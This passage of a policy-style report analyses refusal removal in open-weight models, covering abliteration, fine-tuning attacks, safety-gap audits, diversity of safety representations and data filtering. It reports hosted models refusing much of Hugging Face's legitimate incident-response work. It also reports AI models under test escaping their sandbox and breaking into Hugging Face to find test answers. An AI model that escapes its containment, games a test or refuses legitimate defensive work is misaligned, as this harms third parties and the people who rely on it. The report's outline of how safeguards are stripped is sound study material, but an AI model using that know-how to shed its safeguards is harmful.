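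Transferring a mean difference from a small model to a large one saves little work, because a defender with labeled examples can easily compute it in the large model directly. Transferring a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, saves more because training one takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues needed 30 to 50% less computation to train a good autoencoder for Pythia 160M when they started from one transferred from Pythia 70M. Fitting the map used for the transfer took about 1% as much computation as training an autoencoder from scratch. Defenders who want a detailed inventory of what a model represents would therefore benefit more than those who want a single refusal direction.

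### Testing a model without its safeguards

When a model refuses a dangerous task, auditors who test it only through prompts can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is declining to use it. Zora Che and co-authors argued in 2025 that tampering with a model before testing it gives a better estimate of its worst-case behavior than prompts alone. The auditor alters a copy of the model so that it stops refusing, gives both versions the same dangerous tasks, and measures the difference in their results, called the safety gap.

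An auditor could instead try to trick the original model into answering, but tricks can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one way of disguising requests and to 32% with another. An auditor who relied on such disguises might greatly underestimate what the model knew. By contrast, the models from which Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction scored almost as well as the originals on general knowledge. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it supports the idea that a tampered copy comes closer to the worst case.

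A model without safeguards is also useful as a baseline for judging whether an attack has succeeded. To avoid counting vague replies as successful attacks, Cunningham and colleagues scored each reply that testers got past Anthropic's monitor against a list of criteria. They counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

The shared procedure helps auditors compare models. If auditors used a different method to remove refusals from each model, a large safety gap might reflect either a more dangerous model or a more skillful alteration. Using one method on every model reduces this ambiguity but does not eliminate it, because the method may work better on some models than on others. The audit also sets only a lower limit on the danger, because an attacker might use further training to add abilities that the auditor never tested.

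Such tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model with their safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one system that connected them to the internet and escaped. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The episode harmed Hugging Face, but OpenAI learned more from it about the models' abilities than it would have from a list of refusals.

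### Defenders who need models that answer

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security team reconstructed intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent log data to leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

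Hugging Face did not initially name the models that refused. According to Fortune (2026), a later report from the company identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". They evidently did some of it, so hosted models were of some use to the responders, but a team responding to an attack can't easily plan around a tool that may refuse at any point.

This problem is hard to fix. In tests of Google's probes, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and 20% of those spread over several turns. A responder's log is even harder to classify because it contains the attack itself. A monitor that uses only the text, or only the activations the text produces, can't reliably determine who is asking.

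Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails", so defenders need the same capabilities, and open models are the fastest way to supply them. His business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. In its own, more careful disclosure, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

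The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will examine malicious material. It is weaker evidence that they need to remove refusals, because Hugging Face doesn't say that it altered GLM-5.2, and an unmodified open model may have been enough. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, comes closer to saying that defenders need to remove refusals in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report. He says the team needed a model it could adapt to security research, and lists being able to train it further quickly as one of the advantages. He also says the same properties can help attackers.

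Developers could meet part of the need by giving vetted security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions. That would reduce refusals, but a team would still have to send stolen credentials to another company and get approval before the attack began.

### Attackers who leave the monitor out

An attacker who runs a model privately can leave out the probes and steering vectors. This is the main objection to the defender view, and it is serious for monitoring and steering. Refusal stays removed when a model is copied, but a monitor works only where someone chooses to run it. A shared direction can therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if it saves both the same amount of labor.

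Defenders reply that much use of open-weight models passes through hosting companies, because many people lack the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves. These companies can monitor every request, including requests to modified models that customers have uploaded. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the use hosts cover and whether the most dangerous users are among their customers. A careful terrorist group has reason to avoid hosts, but hosts could still prevent a good deal of harm by catching users who may not avoid them, such as a teenager curious about explosives.

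The disagreement became public after the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia announced an alliance of companies to give defenders open models that they can inspect and control. Its members and OpenAI signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict such models prematurely. Dario Amodei replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. According to Help Net Security, he thinks the opposite is at least as likely where attackers have a strong natural advantage, and he wants models rigorously tested before release to determine whether they raise risk.

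The objection applies less to this kind of testing than to other defensive uses, because an audit doesn't depend on what attackers choose to run. A developer that removes the refusals from its own model and finds a dangerous ability can still decide not to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, hosts and governments can use the same audit only to learn what to prepare for.

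## The view that shared directions change little

The attacker and defender views both assume that shared directions let people do things they otherwise couldn't. A third view is that shared directions change little. People who hold this view accept that one method can remove refusals from many open-weight models, but they think attackers would be about as dangerous if no single method worked on many models.

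The argument for this view has two premises. The first is that attackers can remove a model's safeguards in other ways, so losing one method would hardly hinder them. Arditi and colleagues made this point about their own discovery. The second is that a model doesn't become more capable when it stops refusing, so removing refusals can only expose capabilities it already has. This report reconstructs the second premise, and its connection to the first, from studies of other questions. Some of the researchers whose results support the premises draw more worried conclusions.

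### Other ways to remove safeguards

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models keep refusing after someone tampers with them. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Of the nine kinds of tampering tested, six trained the model on various forms of harmful material, two trained it on harmless material, as an ordinary customer might, and one disturbed its activations while it ran. None erased a refusal direction, so the results show roughly what attackers could do without that method.

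An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers searched for the most harmful version of each attack on each model, but counted it only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, for example from 50% to 45%. Without this limit, an attack can seem to succeed while badly damaging the model's abilities. One Qwen model's test score fell from 59% to 18% without the limit, and a model that damaged probably can't help an attacker much.

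Even with the cap, at least one attack pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Averaged over all the models, the six kinds of harmful training scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker who lost access to one could use another with similar results. Training on harmless material also weakened safeguards, though less. In smaller trials, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 and a Qwen model with 32 billion reached 0.88, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

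Qwen3 chat models usually ended up somewhat less harmful than the base models Alibaba had trained them from. At 4 billion weights, the malicious attacks brought the chat model to 0.76 on average and the base model to 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models ended up more harmful than the base models. They refused about as often, so the difference apparently came from their giving better answers to harmful questions. A developer therefore can't count on ordinary chat training to make tampering harder.

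The hardened models did little better. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. The researchers also applied seven published defenses themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A few helped against a deliberately weakened attack, and one of these cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, which might be enough to stop a careless attacker.

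These results strongly support the first premise, at least for safeguards that consist of refusals. If so many other methods work, a shared direction saves an attacker only the extra effort that the next-easiest method would take. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing refusals from a new model takes 1 hour through a direction and 6 hours through fine-tuning. The shared direction then saves 5 hours. The earlier formula gave a much larger saving because it assumed that attackers without a shared direction would need a separate method for each model, when they can in fact use fine-tuning across models.

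Erasing the refusal direction may also harm the quality of a model's answers less than fine-tuning does. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3 models by having another model rate their answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, while erasing the refusal direction left them almost unchanged. The loss from fine-tuning was smaller in larger models, so this advantage may matter least for those models, which cause the most concern.

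A skilled attacker can also fine-tune a model without damaging it much. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its abilities on benchmarks such as a set of difficult science questions. But they work at OpenAI and used the company's own training system. The two studies suggest that crude fine-tuning reduces quality somewhat and careful fine-tuning requires expertise, whereas using the shared direction avoids both problems. That advantage is real, but far smaller than the advantage of being able to remove refusals at all.

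Even this advantage disappears for some models, which have so few refusals to remove that someone who wants help with hacking has little use for a refusal direction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and reports that safeguards largely did not get in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this without altering the model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also attempted offensive operations during government testing despite its safeguards.

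### Who can do the tampering

People who hold the attacker view can reply that small reductions in the skill and time needed still matter, because they determine who can tamper with a model. An expert may not care whether the job takes one hour or six, while someone who can run a program but not prepare training data may be unable to do it at all. That person is in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, where people can use a method but couldn't have devised it.

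The count by 10a Labs gives this reply some support. People could fine-tune models throughout the period the count covers, but newly modified models became far more common after the free tool for finding refusal directions came out. The part of the rise due to the tool is hard to explain if it saved people little compared with fine-tuning.

But the tool mainly increased the number of people who modify models. The method makes no difference to people who only download modified models, and one competent person with a fine-tuned copy can supply them all. The reply therefore matters most for models that nobody has modified yet, such as obscure ones and those released in the past few days. It also matters for people who want to modify a model privately, perhaps because they don't trust a stranger's copy.

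### What a model can do once it stops refusing

Dombrowski and colleagues also provide the most direct test of the second premise. They measured the safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights. A direct measurement would need dangerous questions and expert answers to them, which would be risky to publish. They used two substitutes instead. One was accuracy on multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The other was the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complied. They multiplied the two:

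effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which is consistent with the second premise. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, with or without safeguards. But while most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

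Because the two numbers are multiplied, the gap widens as models grow. Suppose removal raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The smallest goes from about 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) to 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95), a gap of about 0.5. The largest goes from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in both families.

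This result is evidence against the view that removal changes little. Removal doesn't add to what the model knows, but its user goes from getting almost nothing to getting most of that knowledge, and larger models know more. The original models scored about equally low at every size, so a developer who tests only the version with safeguards could completely miss that the danger grows with size. The first premise still holds, because fine-tuning produced the gap too. A wider gap makes refusal removal by any method more serious, but it doesn't make the shared direction harder to replace.

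The measure is rough. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25 instead of 0, because guessing among four answers gets 25% right. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to measure its knowledge, which would make their figures too high. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

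### Side effects

Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves when there is nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested a Gemma model, a Qwen model and a copy of each with the refusal direction erased. All four predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, using identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw for each of 18 weeks. They made every prediction five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused, so any difference between an original and its copy was a side effect.

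The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both altered models also used fewer words that express uncertainty when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. A shared procedure can therefore have the same intended effect on two models but different side effects, so a person who uses it on a new model can't assume that the side effects will be familiar.

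None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares. This fits the second premise, since removal changed the models' decisions without improving them. The study fits less well with the idea that an altered model differs from the original only in not refusing. Arditi and colleagues had already found that their altered models did worse on a test of truthfulness. An attacker who uses such a model may get overoptimistic plans, although share prices alone are not enough to infer this.

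The study is a draft by one independent researcher, who is unusually open about its problems. He registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism was confirmed. The test of the second was almost useless because hardly any decisions fell below his confidence threshold. For the third, he did not finalise his list of uncertainty words before the experiment. He also discarded a full run after finding that the altered Gemma model came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. Both altered models came from the same publisher, so the effects may partly reflect how that publisher alters models. The Warsaw index of large companies also rose by 15.4% during the period, so it would be useful to repeat the test in a falling market.

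### Adding abilities

Attackers with enough money can go beyond removing refusals and train a model to be better at something dangerous. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model as this attacker might, to comply with harmful requests, search the web and solve biology problems. They also trained a version for hacking.

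The biology version outscored human experts on one set of written questions. The released model scored zero on the same questions because it refused to answer, so much of the gain came from removing refusals, as in the safety-gap study. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill. It also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking version did worse than o3 too. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

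This is fairly good evidence that an attacker in August 2025 couldn't have made gpt-oss-120b far more capable than the other models of the time. A shared refusal direction helps an attacker remove refusals, which takes little effort and exposes what a model already knows. It doesn't help the attacker add new abilities, which takes a lot of effort and had limited results in this case.

OpenAI was assessing its own model and wanted to release it, which is a reason to look for independent checks. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, provided one by working with the company on further tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek that could also search the web. These results are slightly less reassuring than those from the company's own tests.

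### Novices in a laboratory

Even a model that answers everything may not enable its user to do much. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

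Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome. This difference could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on one task, growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they hadn't planned. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even if they didn't finish. They were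 ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The participants' own impressions were less favorable. Those with language models found them less helpful as the weeks went on, while those without increasingly believed they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but, on a task that required exact genetic sequences, often made mistakes that someone with little experience may not notice.

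The trial is relevant to refusal removal because the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate monitors that can block dangerous conversations. If leading closed models gave novices only modest help under those conditions, removing the refusals from a weaker open-weight model probably wouldn't have helped them much more. This supports the view that shared directions change little, but only for novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025. It isn't evidence about trained biologists or about hacking, which requires no laboratory work.

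Results from written tests are more alarming. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. This is compatible with the trial's result, since a model can give correct advice on fixing an experiment, but a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to carry out the answer. It is therefore risky to use written tests alone to judge the danger of a model that doesn't refuse requests, and equally risky to assume that beginners in 2026 would do no better than those in the trial.

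### Marginal risk

The view that shared directions change little is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing this risk in open models. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes it, an analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and defenses that would exist without open models, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people often disagreed because they had studied different steps.

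TamperBench suggests that removing a model's refusals through a shared direction differs little from removing them in some other way. A separate comparison is between a world with a given open-weight model, which people will strip of its refusals by some method, and a world without it. A small difference in the first comparison doesn't imply a small difference in the second, so anyone who says that shared directions change little may be right about the method and still have no grounds for thinking the model's release harmless.

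OpenAI made the second comparison for gpt-oss in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both, partly because another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues note that they didn't give the other models the same harmful training. Those models' worst-case capabilities were therefore higher than their scores showed, so the comparison overstates the added risk from gpt-oss.

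Using o3 as the comparison has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. A real attacker would face refusals and monitoring and would probably get less, so an open model without refusals adds more risk than this comparison of raw ability suggests.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead. If each new open model scores only 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each adds little, but ten such releases add 30 points. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the related point that a comparison at release can't show how much harm a model will eventually cause, because people keep modifying it. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models.

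### How far open models trail closed ones

No open-weight model has recently matched the best closed models on broad measures, so the effect of removing refusals depends heavily on how far behind open-weight models are. If they were years behind, removing their refusals would mostly expose abilities that the world had had time to prepare for. If they caught up, anyone could have the newest abilities without safeguards on the day of release.

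Recent estimates fall between these extremes. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, the research organization Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The change is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, and it doesn't suggest that they are catching up.

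The lag seems to be longer in hacking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, as of October 16, 2026, for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that scored highest on its index of hacking ability. The two organizations use different tests, so Epoch AI's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

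A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate can't predict how soon open models will make similar jumps. A 2026 joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. CAISI had reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, even though that model was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

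These lags also mean that the reassuring studies are out of date. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, those available in late 2026 have probably overtaken the closed models that Hong's participants used in the summer of 2025, and gpt-oss-120b is no longer a good guide to what an attacker can download. Nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with current models, so the best evidence that unrestricted models give novices little help comes from models weaker than those attackers can now tamper with.

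An open model can do harm even if it lags behind closed ones. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Closed models may well have been able to do the same months earlier, but their developers could watch for such use and close accounts. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but they have very little time if an attack works before the update arrives.

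## The view that developers should make safety representations less alike

The fourth view is that developers should make the safety representations of open-weight models less alike. The other three take the similarity as given and differ over who benefits from it. If each model represented refusal differently, or in a way that no single direction captures, a method that works on one model might fail on another. The argument comes from computer security, where researchers have long held that identical systems fail together.

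### Identical computers

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compares computers with ecosystems, which become vulnerable to disease when a few species dominate. Manufacturers try to make every copy of a product identical. This makes software easier to write, debug and distribute, but it also means an attack developed on one machine is likely to work on thousands. If attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular machine, most machines wouldn't be worth attacking, and the few sites with valuable information could use stronger protection.

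Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing every detail of a program that its users don't depend on. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, makes many arbitrary choices, such as how much memory to reserve for a piece of data. They changed a compiler so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to the larger blocks of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program stopped working because it relied on the exact distance between two items in memory. In tests on two other programs, the change barely affected speed.

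Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the argument to Microsoft. Windows accounted for 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and worms such as Slammer had spread rapidly because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government, and that competing systems should have to work together. The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job at a security company after the report came out.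 He spoke of "total vindication" after Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add diversity to Windows Vista by scrambling its code.

Randomization had already proved weaker than it looked. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server on a Linux system that loaded a standard code library at a position in memory chosen at random from 65,536. A wrong guess crashed one process, but the server replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the researchers could try the positions one after another. They broke in after 216 seconds on average.

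Choosing a new layout after every wrong guess would only double that time, because the attacker would need 65,536 guesses on average instead of 32,768. Adding possible positions helps much more, because each extra binary digit doubles the search. With 24 extra digits, a 216-second search would take more than a century. Shacham and colleagues therefore considered moving from 32-bit to 64-bit computers, which have far more addresses, the most promising remedy.

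### Algorithms that make the same mistakes

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) made a related argument about automated decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They showed that a shared scoring algorithm can look like the best choice to each organization, even though society would do better with less accurate but independent judgments. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of qualified job applicants. If ten employers use it, they all reject the same 10%. If each employer instead uses its own method, which wrongly rejects 20%, and the errors are independent, only about one qualified applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten.

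In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended the concern to organizations whose systems share a component, such as a language model or training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes their work as supporting the hypothesis that such sharing makes it more common for the same people to be excluded everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of exclusion, and warns against a quick analogy with single-crop farming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market could lose to monoculture and finds no grave risk in the kind of market it models. Both papers are mainly about hiring, where the harm comes from accidental errors. Attackers who remove refusals act deliberately and can choose which model to attack, so neither the worry about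 hiring nor the reassurance applies directly to language model safety.

Having many developers doesn't guarantee that their models will differ. Models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), AI coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions shared a substantial number of failures. None of these results is about refusal, but they suggest that a developer who wants an unusual safety representation will have to design one deliberately.

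### Variety without a secret

Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues point out in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* that most defenses based on variety need a secret. Forrest and colleagues described their random choices as automatically generated "secrets" that an attacker would need in order to break in. But someone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights, and can run any text through it as often as they like without crashing a server or alerting anyone.

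A program layout that stays fixed after the build has a similar weakness, because an attacker can probe it repeatedly. Shacham and colleagues discuss a proposal to rebuild programs periodically, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do that to copies on other people's machines.

Open-weight models already differ a good deal numerically, since each has its own refusal direction. This offers little protection, because an attacker can find any model's direction with the same procedure, which takes the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. More variety of this kind would therefore add no protection, and new designs would help only if they made the procedure fail.

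One form of variety does not depend on secrecy. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several versions of a program on the same input and watch for differences in their behavior, so an attacker has to compromise every version with one input. A company that hosts language models could similarly pass each request to several monitors that work differently. But the method requires the defender to run all the versions, and an attacker with a private copy of a model runs only the version they want.

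Another difference from computer security is that the attacker chooses the target. If a network is split evenly between ten incompatible operating systems, a worm written for one reaches only a tenth of the computers. But an attacker choosing among ten equally capable open-weight models with different safeguards picks the one whose refusals are easiest to remove, so the other nine safeguards make no difference.

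Varied safety representations would therefore do more to slow down people who publish modified versions of every new release than to stop an attacker who needs only one model. This could still be useful, since most users of modified models get them from those publishers.

### Variety between models and refusal that is harder to remove

Developers could make their models differ from one another without making refusal harder to remove from any one of them. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied have different refusal directions, but removing a single direction was enough to disable refusal in each model. Conversely, if every developer used the same method to spread refusal across many directions, their models would be as alike as they are now, but each would be harder to tamper with through a single direction.

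Suppose a model's activations contain three numbers. The first rises when a request is about weapons, the second when it is about cyberattacks, and the third when it is about fraud, and the model refuses if any of them is above 2. A direction estimated from requests about weapons involves only the first number, so a model altered along that direction would still refuse requests about cyberattacks and fraud. To remove every refusal, an attacker would need more examples and more directions. Spreading refusal across several directions therefore raises m, the work on each model, in the formula F/N + m, while variety between models lowers N, the number of models that one method works on.

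A developer has more incentive to spread refusal than to only make its model unusual. Spreading refusal makes the model harder to tamper with in this way, whatever competitors do, whereas a method devised for an unusual model may be just as easy to apply. The proposal to train models on more varied refusals is an attempt to spread refusal, although people sometimes describe it as diversity.

Neither approach blocks an attacker who uses fine-tuning instead, which weakened the safeguards of every model in TamperBench.

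### What variety would cost defenders

If safety representations were less alike, auditors could no longer count on one method to remove refusals from every model. An auditor who found a small safety gap might not know whether the model lacked dangerous abilities or the method had failed on an unfamiliar design. Forrest and colleagues admitted that their randomization would also complicate testing, but argued that a program that keeps working under many random variations deserves more trust than one that hasn't been tested this way. This argument is weaker for language models, because nobody has a precise specification of what a model should do in every case, and training many variants of a large model would be very expensive.

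Defenders would also have to repeat work. A host with ten groups of models that each need a different monitor has to devise ten monitors instead of one. An attacker who needs only one model still has to defeat only one design, so variety could easily add more work for defenders than for attackers.

New designs may also contain mistakes. Security specialists distrust "security through obscurity" partly because secret encryption methods have often proved seriously flawed once revealed. A refusal mechanism that only one company has studied could likewise have undiscovered flaws. Shacham and colleagues found that even ordinary randomization makes programs harder to debug and support.

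Geer and colleagues wanted to limit such drawbacks by combining variety with common standards, so that different systems could still exchange documents and data. An AI developer could do the same by building an unusual model and publishing a standard tool for monitoring it. But a tool that reads refusal or harmfulness from the model's activations would show attackers where the model represents them, whereas a standard interface to ordinary software needn't reveal how the program arranges its memory. The developer could give the tool only to trusted auditors, but then small hosts and independent researchers, who benefit most from open weights, would have to do without it.

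### Why no developer wants to go first

A developer that adopted an unusual design would bear all the drawbacks of doing so, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose five developers make equally capable models, and a new design causes each of them a loss of 10 units through extra testing and lower quality. If all five adopt it, misuse falls, which is worth 100 units to the public and 6 to each developer. The total benefit is 130 units and the total loss is 50, but no developer has a commercial reason to adopt the design, because each would lose 10 units and gain only 6.

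If each developer gained 15 instead, all five would profit from adopting the design together. But if one refused, attackers could use its model, and the other four would each lose 10. A developer that doubts its competitors will adopt the design will therefore wait. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that attackers can switch models without difficulty. If switching is difficult, an agreement among only some of the developers still has some benefit.

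Agreement among developers is even less valuable because older models are already public. If every developer adopted a better design now, it would protect only the abilities that those models lack. Those abilities could be considerable if open models keep improving quickly.

Developers have coordinated little so far. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to release, with no shared standards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Petropoulos and colleagues want common standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models.

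Geer and colleagues also thought that the market wouldn't produce variety by itself and that governments would have to require it. A rule for AI developers could instead require a set level of resistance to tampering and let each developer decide how to achieve it, which would avoid forcing companies to be different for its own sake. The rule would still have to cover developers in several countries, including China and the United States, or attackers could use the models it left out.

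### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A rival proposal is for developers to remove documents on dangerous subjects from the training data, so that removing a model's refusals would expose less knowledge of those subjects. In the safety-gap example, the largest Llama model without refusals scored about 0.81 for effective dangerous capability. If filtering reduced its accuracy to 25%, the level achieved by guessing, the score would fall to about 0.24 (0.25 × 0.95).

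O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning a set of biology facts used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

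The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on the removed subjects. A model could score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

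The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models given defenses after they were finished. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

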